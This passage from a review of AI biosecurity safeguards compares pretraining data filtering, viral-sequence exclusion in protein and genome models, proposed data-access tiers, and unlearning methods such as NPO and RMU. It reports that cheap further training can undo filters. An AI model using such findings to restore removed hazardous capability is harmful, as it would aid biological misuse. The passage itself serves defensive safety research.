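| Filter, first 500 billion tokens | Filter, last 50 billion tokens | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options apart | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
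|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were presented separately, all four filtered models scored about the same as blind guessing. O'Brien and colleagues write in their plain-language account that the best filters bring the biology score near chance. That holds for this version of the test but not for the multiple-choice version, where the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones scored 9 to 12 points above it. On that version, filtering removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered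 model's margin over chance.

Most of what remained was probably skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues made the corrected multiple-choice set by removing the 405 questions that all three checking models could answer from the options alone. The best of the three had got 54.7% of the original questions right that way, so it still got about a third of the questions left in the set right. The filtered models scored close to that with the questions in view. The checking models were much larger, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the chance-level scores on the other version.

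O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models did badly because the filter had removed exam-style text and left them unused to the format. They further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten, so the filtered model seems to lack the knowledge rather than practice with the format.

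Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where its score rose from 47% to 54%. Removing biology papers is unlikely to improve that skill. The extra multiple-choice training raised the same score by eight to ten points, so LAMBADA scores seem to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. Differences of a point or two between the filters also mean little, because with 868 questions, chance alone can move a score by about three points.

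O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that deleting around a tenth of the data harmed the model so little, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This seems right for general tests but is less convincing for virology, which they didn't test. They acknowledge that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested their filter only on relatively weak models. They stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full set of biology questions, and it reached 52.8%. Other open-weight models of similar or smaller size score between 61% and 72%, after much more training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same filter would keep a stronger model's score near chance.

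The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as many steps as models protected by the best post-training methods. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and found that a subject was harder to restore when it was both filtered out and actively suppressed during pretraining than when it was only filtered out.

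### Anthropic's experiment

In the same month, Anthropic published its own test, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers covered chemical, radiological and nuclear material as well as biological, and put more effort into comparing classifiers. They count six methods but describe five, two of which came in two versions.

The most computationally demanding method gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a large Anthropic model, written rules about CBRN content and had it flag documents that broke them. A less demanding one fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples. Another compared two models, one of which had been trained on a lot of CBRN material. If that model predicted a document much better than the ordinary model did, the document probably dealt with CBRN topics. The two simplest methods used no language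 model. One learned which words and pairs of neighbouring words tend to appear in hazardous text, and the other measured how often a document mentioned names from a list.

To compare them, Chen and colleagues needed documents already labelled as harmful or harmless. None existed, so they had language models write some by answering WMDP questions and ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. On these synthetic documents, the large model with written rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model with 0.94.

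The large model needed too much compute to run on a whole pretraining collection, so the small one scanned it. Chen and colleagues then tested whether adding a second classifier would improve the filter. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, probably because the small model already caught most of those documents. Adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse, although it should have helped, judging by F1 scores. The finished model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling.

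Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons, both plausible. The first is that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a classifier can do very well on tidy exam answers but poorly on forum posts, scanned reports and half-relevant papers. The second is that harm may be hard to define in written instructions, while a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down. In a two-step filter, the second classifier usually rechecks what the first has flagged, so if it clears hazardous documents by mistake, they go back into the training data. The finished model would then be much like one trained on unfiltered data, and a small rise in its score could easily be noise.

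This is probably the experiment's most useful finding for anyone building a filter, because a developer who chose between the classifiers by F1 score would have picked the worse one. Only training the models showed that it was worse. O'Brien and colleagues avoided part of the problem by including labelled web documents in their classifier's training data, although the labels came from a language model.

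Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To keep the amount of data equal, they drew the filtered collection from a larger pool, so the filtered model saw new documents where O'Brien and colleagues' models saw some repeats. This is the cleaner design for a company that has enough extra text. Chen and colleagues also tried several filter thresholds. When the filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if there is no sharp line between hazardous documents and the rest of the field.

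### Why 33% and 2.9 points are the same result

Anthropic reported that filtering cut harmful capability by 33%. Its medium-sized model's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. The 33% is the reduction in how far the model scored above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The 33% counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

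- margin above chance without filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points
- margin above chance with filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points
- share of the margin lost: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Filtering lowered the model's score by 2.9 points, or about three fewer correct answers in every hundred questions. That is a loss of 33% of its measurable knowledge, meaning the part of its score above the 25% that anyone gets by guessing. Dividing 2.9 by the full score of 33.7 gives 8.6%, which is misleading because it treats the 25% as knowledge that filtering could have removed.

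The percentage reduction is the better measure of what filtering did, but it doesn't show how little knowledge there was to remove. After correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model could answer about one question in nine and the filtered model about one in thirteen. Neither would be much use as a source on the subject. Because both models scored only slightly above chance, small errors in their scores also change the percentage a lot. Chen and colleagues report an error range of ±0.4 points for each accuracy score. At the extremes of those ranges, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

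The choice of unit matters most when comparing experiments. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the weak filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 41.2%. This 11.6-point drop is four times Anthropic's, but as a share of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, it is 42% compared with Anthropic's 33%. Most of the apparent difference therefore arises because the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* had more knowledge to lose. Even the comparison of shares is rough, because Anthropic's questions went beyond biology and it doesn't appear to have corrected for shortcuts such as choosing the longest option. That makes it hard to tell how much of its unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin was knowledge.

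Anthropic found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results in mathematics were noisier, better at some thresholds and worse at others. The 33% figure comes from one of several thresholds, and a figure selected this way tends to slightly overstate the effect. Still, two teams using different filters, data and models both removed a good part of the hazardous knowledge they targeted without obvious damage elsewhere. That is fairly strong evidence that filtering works as intended in models of this size, although Anthropic later came to doubt that it offers enough protection.

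### Training on false documents

Teaching a model false information might help more than leaving out true information. Anthropic researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried the same with hazard-related biology. They had Claude write two versions of the hazard-related papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and the other crudely scrambled and full of school-level cell biology. They then mixed these versions into the data for the last stage of training.

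The false documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and on several tests they raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues found this surprising, since learning wrong facts shouldn't help a model answer correctly. They suspect that the biology-themed text made the models better at spotting cues in multiple-choice questions. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false picture. A more carefully written set of false documents might work better, but it would take a lot of work to produce, and a model trained on it would also give wrong answers to honest researchers.

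### Documents supplied after training

The more serious limit is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it.

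This test is easier than real use in some respects. The model always receives the right passage, whereas a real search returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and answering a question about an abstract is much easier than using its contents in a project. But the filtered models could understand the passages without having learned the subject, because general scientific literacy was enough. A filter that also removed this ability would make the model useless for ordinary biology. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, stopped models from using the supplied text, but it is much easier to undo than filtering.

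In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues note that search tools may weaken filtering where the information is easy to find. In an earlier version, they also argued that the model adds little, because a person who can give it a search tool can also use the tool directly. That argument was doubtful, since AI models considerably helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial, who had internet access with or without a model.

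Lead author O'Brien no longer believes this reassurance. In a post written in the autumn, O'Brien (2026) attributes it to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. AI agents can now search, read, write code and run experiments for days at a time, so even a user who already has the documents gains a lot from a capable model. O'Brien worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution. In his view, a robust safeguard for open-weight models would have to stop them from reasoning about the hazardous subject as well as from learning it, and nobody yet knows how to build one. One reader asked which companies he meant, having seen very little from open-weight developers about filtering.

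Filtering is still useful when a model can look up what the filter removed. The developer of a closed service has to monitor those lookups anyway, and good monitoring makes filtering less necessary. But monitoring sometimes fails, and a user then gets less from a model that has to find the material than from one that already knows it. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor lookups at all, so monitoring can't replace filtering there. Filtering such a model increases the effort that misuse requires, though the increase shrinks as search tools and general reasoning improve.

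A reader of O'Brien's post raised a related objection, that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from first principles. People once did, and the general reasoning it takes is also what makes a model useful. The models in these experiments were far too weak to test this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an unsolved question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering because they learn more from each example. If they do, the documents a filter misses will matter more as models grow.

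### What kinds of content filtering can suppress

Filtering also works better for some kinds of content than for others. Other researchers have removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data, with disappointing results. Their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to see some harmful text in training to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. A scientific fact is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so deleting them can keep a model from learning it. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from almost anywhere in the data. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-weight models from the earlier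 work, one of them filtered for toxic text, and found that the filtering gave little lasting protection. The models were small, but the explanation fits the results for both kinds of content.

It also suggests that a filter should work best when it covers a subject broadly, because a model can partly fill a narrow gap using related material. The evidence so far supports this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that removing whole areas of science or engineering can give durable protection, while removing more specialised scientific topics has not. This is a problem for developers, who would much prefer to remove a few dangerous topics and keep the rest of the field.

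## Filtering viral sequences from biological models

Some AI models are trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, which makes it easier for developers to decide what to remove. Web pages aren't labelled as hazardous or harmless, but public databases record which organism each protein or piece of DNA came from. A developer who wants to leave out viruses can mostly rely on those labels instead of training a classifier.

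### What biological models learn

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are twenty common kinds, and biologists give each one a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. In one common method, software hides some of the letters and the model learns to predict them from the rest. Genome models learn from DNA, which is written in only four letters. Evo 2, a genome model developed by the Arc Institute and its partners, learned by predicting the next letter (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). Its larger version trained on 9.3 trillion letters.

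The model can learn a lot about what sequences do without being given their functions, because the sequences come from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce. A change that would break an important protein is rare in nature, so the model gives it a low probability. Researchers can therefore estimate whether a mutation does damage by comparing the probabilities of the normal and mutated sequences. Evo 2, for example, can help judge mutations in BRCA1, a human gene in which some mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. Some biological models can also write new sequences, including designs for proteins that don't exist in nature.

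These abilities are dual-use when the sequence belongs to a virus, because accurately predicting how mutations affect the virus could help someone design a vaccine or make it more dangerous.

Biological models are usually much smaller than leading language models because they specialise in one kind of data. Evo 2's larger version has 40 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Beam, and many protein models have under a billion. A university laboratory can often afford to train or adapt a model of that size. Many developers are academics who want others to check their work and build on it, so they publish the weights. Brixi and colleagues also released Evo 2's code and training data, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from one hosting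 site and the training data more than 48,000 times.

Some developers publish only part of their work. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the ESM3 family of protein models, offers three sizes through an online interface but has released the weights of only a small one, ESM3-open.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Experts had raised concerns about misuse after the release of Evo 1, the previous version, and the team wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

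The team then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. These results are encouraging, but they describe the model as released, and Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get round the exclusion.

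The ESM3-open developers also removed data related to viruses, according to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. They removed some proteins from organisms on a US Department of Agriculture list of dangerous agents and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

Both exclusions are broad. Evo 2's filter removed plant viruses as well as human ones, and harmless viruses as well as dangerous ones. This fits the evidence from language models that broad filters last better than narrow ones, but excluding so much makes the models less useful to people who study viruses for legitimate reasons. The models are still useful for other work. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used Evo 2, among other models, to design viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day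 treat infections that antibiotics can't.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, call filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for genome models, but each developer decides alone whether to filter and how much. The developers of the *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, deliberately trained it on viruses. They judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals. That judgement may be reasonable for their model, but they did not need approval from anyone outside the team.

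### Testing the filter on 23 protein models

Brixi and colleagues' checks show that Evo 2 performs poorly on human viruses, but not how well it would have performed without the exclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made this comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained 23 models from scratch, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, all with the same design as ESM-2, a widely used protein model.

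The full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. The researchers made four filtered versions, each excluding everything the narrower ones did and more.

| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
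| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The widest filter exists because a model might learn about a viral protein from a closely related protein in another organism. Database labels can't identify these relatives, so the researchers found them by comparing sequences. The labels also had a few gaps. For instance, three viruses that cause human disease had no human host on record, so the researchers added them to a list by hand.

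They gave the models three kinds of test, each on both viral and non-viral proteins:

- **Filling in blanks.** The researchers hid one amino acid at a time and recorded how much probability the model gave to the correct one. The test proteins were not in the training data.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** In earlier laboratory experiments, scientists had changed proteins in many small ways and measured how well each version worked. The model ranked the same changes from least to most damaging. A score of 1 means that its ranking matched the laboratory's exactly, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.
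- **Predicting contacts.** A protein folds up, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up touching. The researchers used patterns inside the model to predict which ones touch.

On the fill-in-the-blank test, filtering made models of every size worse at viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. In the models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter lowered the typical probability of the correct viral amino acid by about 10%, and the widest by about 15%. The widest filter removed 42 times as many proteins, but its effect was about 1.6 times as large. The narrowest filter, which removed about one protein in a thousand, therefore provided most of the benefit, although the wider filters added more in larger models.

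The mutation test is closer to what someone misusing the model would want, and filtering made a clear difference on it only in the two largest sizes. The average score on viral proteins fell by 0.068 in the models with 650 million weights and by 0.124 in those with 3 billion. On the contact test, the filter that removed all viruses lowered the largest model's score on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, while its score on non-viral proteins rose slightly.

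### Why larger models lost more

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models because they can learn more about viral proteins when the training data includes them. A very small model learns little about these proteins even when trained on all of them, so removing them changes little.

The researchers measured this by comparing how much each kind of model improved between the smallest size and the largest. On the mutation test with viral proteins, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 and the models trained without any viruses gained 0.071:

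0.071 / 0.196 = 36%

The filtered models therefore got 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement on viral proteins and 99% of it on non-viral proteins. This is close to ideal for a filter, since a developer can build a bigger model and keep nearly all of the benefit for ordinary biology while losing most of it for viruses. The 36% is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, because there were only 31 sets of experiments on viral proteins and the researchers trained just one model of each kind.

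Other researchers have found that filtering also has a stronger effect on larger language models. The protein models would probably have shown a larger effect with more training, because the gap on viral proteins was still widening when training stopped at 150,000 steps. The original ESM-2 was trained for 500,000 steps.

One virus family accounted for most of the lost performance, again because the unfiltered models had predicted its proteins much better than any other family's. In the largest model trained without viruses, this family made up about 78% of the total performance loss on the fill-in-the-blank test, counting only families with at least 20 test proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. Six of the 31 sets of experiments came from this family, and their scores fell by 0.342 on average. The average drop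 was 0.124 across all 31 sets, but about 0.07 across the other 25.

Most of the loss on the fill-in-the-blank test involved viruses that infect humans but are not on the official lists of dangerous pathogens, and for some other virus families, filtering barely changed the mutation predictions. Both findings make the headline result less reassuring. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are, so filtering might remove more capability from a model that understands a wider range of viruses. But without filtering, such a model would also be more worrying than the ones in this experiment.

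### What filtering means for open release

Maiwald and colleagues found that further training could restore almost all of the lost performance, for about $80 of computing at most.

That price leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. Modifying the model also takes some skill in machine learning. The filter therefore stops people who use the model without modifying it, who are probably most of its users. It is a much weaker barrier to specialists, who are also the people most likely to be able to use a prediction about a viral protein. A developer who wouldn't publish the unfiltered model should hesitate to publish the filtered one, because a skilled user can turn the filtered model into something close to the unfiltered one for little money.

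The same caution applies to language models. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted far more retraining than other safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo it with about $50 of computing.

The cost of getting around filtering rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But most of today's biological models are small, so this doesn't help much with them. A better argument for release is that these models may not be very dangerous. The tests measured how well they predict properties of viral proteins, and nobody has established how the scores relate to the chance of real harm.

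Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that excluded knowledge can sometimes be recovered quickly, and that some of it may be present in the model despite the filtering. The Evo 2 developers' own checks don't rule this out, because a model can produce useless answers about viruses and still contain information relevant to them. The 36% result also supports the finding. Among models trained without viral proteins, larger ones were still somewhat better at predicting viral mutations, so some of what a model learns from other organisms evidently applies to viruses too.

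Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on filtering as the only defence, though they add that it isn't completely ineffective. They tested only Evo 2, and its abilities with viruses remained modest. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account, Wei, Siegel and Henderson put its score for predicting mutation effects at around 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider far too low for reliable malicious use. Their finding is therefore more useful as a warning about how to test future models than as evidence that Evo 2 is dangerous now. A developer who checks only what the released model produces may overestimate how much the filter removed.

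### Restricting new data at its source

Filtering is easy to undo largely because the missing data is readily available. One response is to restrict access to that data. Developers would then have less to filter, and people trying to retrain an open-weight model would have less to use.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.

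| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave, including whether they could cross between species | Only people with a verified identity |
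| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure environment |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening, inside a secure environment |

The secure environments at the top two levels would work like those that already hold patient records. OpenSAFELY, in England, lets approved researchers send analysis code to the health data and releases only checked results. An environment for pathogen data could also stop researchers from removing the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. But existing systems haven't had to handle large AI training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that adding enough computing power would be expensive. They want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

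Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. They chose these features because of problems with earlier schemes. Committees that control access to human genetic data, for example, can take months to reply, and scientists have few ways to challenge a refusal.

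The proposal has considerable support among scientists, though its extent is easy to misread. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the group endorsed data controls in general at a conference, and the five levels are a smaller team's attempt to design them. *Science* published a version by twelve authors, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

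The October experiment gives the proposal some support. In the models with 650 million weights, filtering mainly affected the virus families that the researchers had removed. This suggests that training on one family can't easily make up for missing data on another, so controlling the data for a few families could limit what models learn about them without harming other research. Maiwald is an author of both the experiment and the proposal, but the experiment tests the proposal's main assumption fairly directly, and the results could have contradicted it.

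Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could make it easier to release models openly. If an attacker can't get the data needed to restore a removed ability, the developer has less reason to keep the weights private.

### Objections to restricting the data

The biggest limitation is that the rules would cover only new data. Existing viral sequences would stay public, and the $80 figure is based on public sequences, so the levels can't fix the weakness that the experiment found. They could still keep future models from learning much more than today's, especially if the most useful data would come from expensive laboratory work that nobody has done yet.

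Bloomfield and colleagues suspect that a genetic sequence alone reveals little about how a virus will spread or how ill it will make people, so their upper levels concentrate on measurements of what viruses do. They admit that this could be wrong, because some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. The protein experiment is a mild example, since its models learned only from sequences and the larger unfiltered ones still became better at predicting viral mutations. If sequences turn out to be enough, the most important data would sit at level 1, which has the lightest restrictions and covers what virologists share most often. Moving it to a higher level would protect more but disrupt far more ordinary research.

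Restricting data could also delay the response to an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia scientist who admires the proposal asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues include an exemption under which governments would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and sharing data is most valuable before anyone is sure. Scientists also rely on earlier work on a new virus's relatives, which would stay restricted if the exemption covered only the new virus. A sensible exemption would probably have to cover related viruses too and take effect automatically at the first sign of an unusual outbreak.

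Restrictions could also make it harder to tell what other people's models can do. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of these models, points out that outsiders can't easily judge a model trained on private or state-controlled data. If valuable pathogen data moves into closed collections, more models may become hard to judge. And since data crosses borders easily, the scheme depends on every country with major biological laboratories adopting similar rules. Bloomfield and colleagues expect countries to cooperate because none benefits from the spread of dangerous capabilities. That seems optimistic, since governments also see biological AI as a competition.

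The other option is to control access to the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes checking users more strictly for riskier tools. This would also cover models trained on data already public, which the data levels can't do. But the developer of a high-risk model would have to keep its weights private, because nobody can check who is running a downloaded copy. Many academic developers would find that hard to accept, and it is too late for models like Evo 2, whose weights have already been released.

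## Unlearning hazardous knowledge after training

A developer can filter data only before training, but many hazards are discovered afterwards. Safety testers may find that a trained model contains more knowledge of virology than anyone intended, or experts may decide that a subject is more dangerous than they had thought. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model did not choose its training data. Filtering the data and training again would solve the problem, but it would repeat the most expensive stage of development.

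Unlearning changes an already trained model, usually with a short round of fine-tuning. It also needs far less labelling than filtering, which has to judge every document in the collection. Standard unlearning methods need labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues point out that unlearning also helps when a closed service lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, because the company can afterwards remove hazardous knowledge that the customers added.

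### Two opposing objectives

Research on unlearning grew largely out of privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete their records, the ideal result is the model the company would have got by training without those records. Hazardous knowledge is harder to delimit than a person's records. The forget set, the data whose knowledge the developer wants to remove, is a sample of writing about the subject, so the method also has to remove related knowledge that isn't in the sample. The retain set is also a sample, representing everything the model should still be able to do.

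Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small:

total loss = suppression loss on the forget set + *λ* × retention loss on the retain set

The suppression loss is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retention loss is small when the model behaves on the retain set as it did before unlearning. The constant *λ* sets the weight on retention. If it is zero, the loss does not penalize damage to the rest of the model's abilities, and if it is very large, the model hardly changes. The main methods differ mostly in their choice of suppression loss.

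### Raising the loss on forget data

The oldest approach, gradient ascent, makes the texts in the forget set less likely by reversing ordinary training. Ordinary training lowers −log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *y* after a prompt *x*. Gradient ascent raises this quantity on the forget set.

One problem is that this quantity has no upper limit. It grows by about 0.69 each time the probability halves, however small the probability already is. Training therefore has no natural stopping point, and each further step changes weights that the model also uses for other things. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem. The loss penalises the original words but doesn't constrain what replaces them, so the model may end up producing gibberish.

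Li and colleagues found both problems when they tested LLMU, a method built on gradient ascent, on the model Zephyr-7B. It lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions by only 4.2 points but its MMLU score by 13.4. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation from 1 to 10, the model fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

An obvious fix, called gradient difference, is to add ordinary training on the retain set. This supplies the missing retention loss, but the suppression loss still has no limit. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports results from using both methods to make models forget a set of fictional authors. On the larger forget set, plain gradient ascent reduced a general usefulness score to zero at all three model sizes. Gradient difference still left the largest model producing gibberish.

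### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives the suppression loss a floor. It adapts a common form of post-training in which developers show a model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every forget text as a rejected answer and has no preferred one. Its loss is

(2 / *β*) × average of log(1 + *r*^*β*), with *r* = π_new(*y* | *x*) / π_old(*y* | *x*)

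Here π_old is the probability the original model gave to the forget text, π_new is the probability the edited model gives it, and *β* is a positive constant the developer chooses. As the text becomes less likely, *r* and the loss both approach zero.

Each NPO step is the same as a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^*β* / (1 + *r*^*β*). At the start *r* is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. With *β* set to 1, the multiplier is about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than it was (*r* = 0.01). NPO therefore makes only small updates on texts it has already suppressed, which is where gradient ascent does much of its damage. With a very small *β*, the multiplier hardly falls and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent.

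Negative preference optimization (NPO) still usually needs a retention loss. In Turani and colleagues' tests, the largest model kept most of its usefulness after NPO, but the smallest lost a good deal.

### RMU

Li and colleagues released Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. It ignores the model's output probabilities and works on its activations. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, and the next layer takes that list as its input. These lists are the activations. RMU scrambles them on hazardous text and holds them steady on other text:

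total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

forget loss = average over forget tokens *t* of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens *t* of ‖*M*₀(*t*) − *M*(*t*)‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- *M*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* at one chosen layer of the model being edited.
- *M*₀(*t*) is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model.
- **u** is a random direction, meaning a list of random numbers scaled to length 1. RMU draws it once and then keeps it fixed.
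- *c* sets how far along that direction the activations should go.
- *α* sets the weight of the retain loss, as *λ* did above.
- ‖·‖² is the squared length of a list, so each loss measures the distance between two lists.

The forget loss pulls the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that making the activations much larger than normal in an early layer leaves later layers unable to process them. The retain loss penalises any change to the activations on harmless text. RMU measures both losses at one layer and adjusts the weights of only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method practical for larger models.

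For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers that question writers had used for WMDP. For cybersecurity, it consisted of filtered material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. RMU didn't use the test questions, but the biology questions came from the same papers, so the test probably made RMU look somewhat more effective than one written from other sources would have. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general knowledge.

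The retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts for it, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text tended to teach the model what it was supposed to unlearn. This choice helps explain why RMU also damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the retain loss did not specifically protect.

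Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models that were strong for their size at the time. Each cell shows the score before RMU, then the score after it.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
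| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

These results were far better than those of earlier methods, and RMU became the standard comparison for later work. With the correction for guessing, Yi-34B's biology score fell from about 67% to about 8%, while its MMLU score fell by two points. Li and colleagues also tried to read the answers directly from the edited model's activations, and did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge, but conceded that, because it edits only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

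### Circuit breaking

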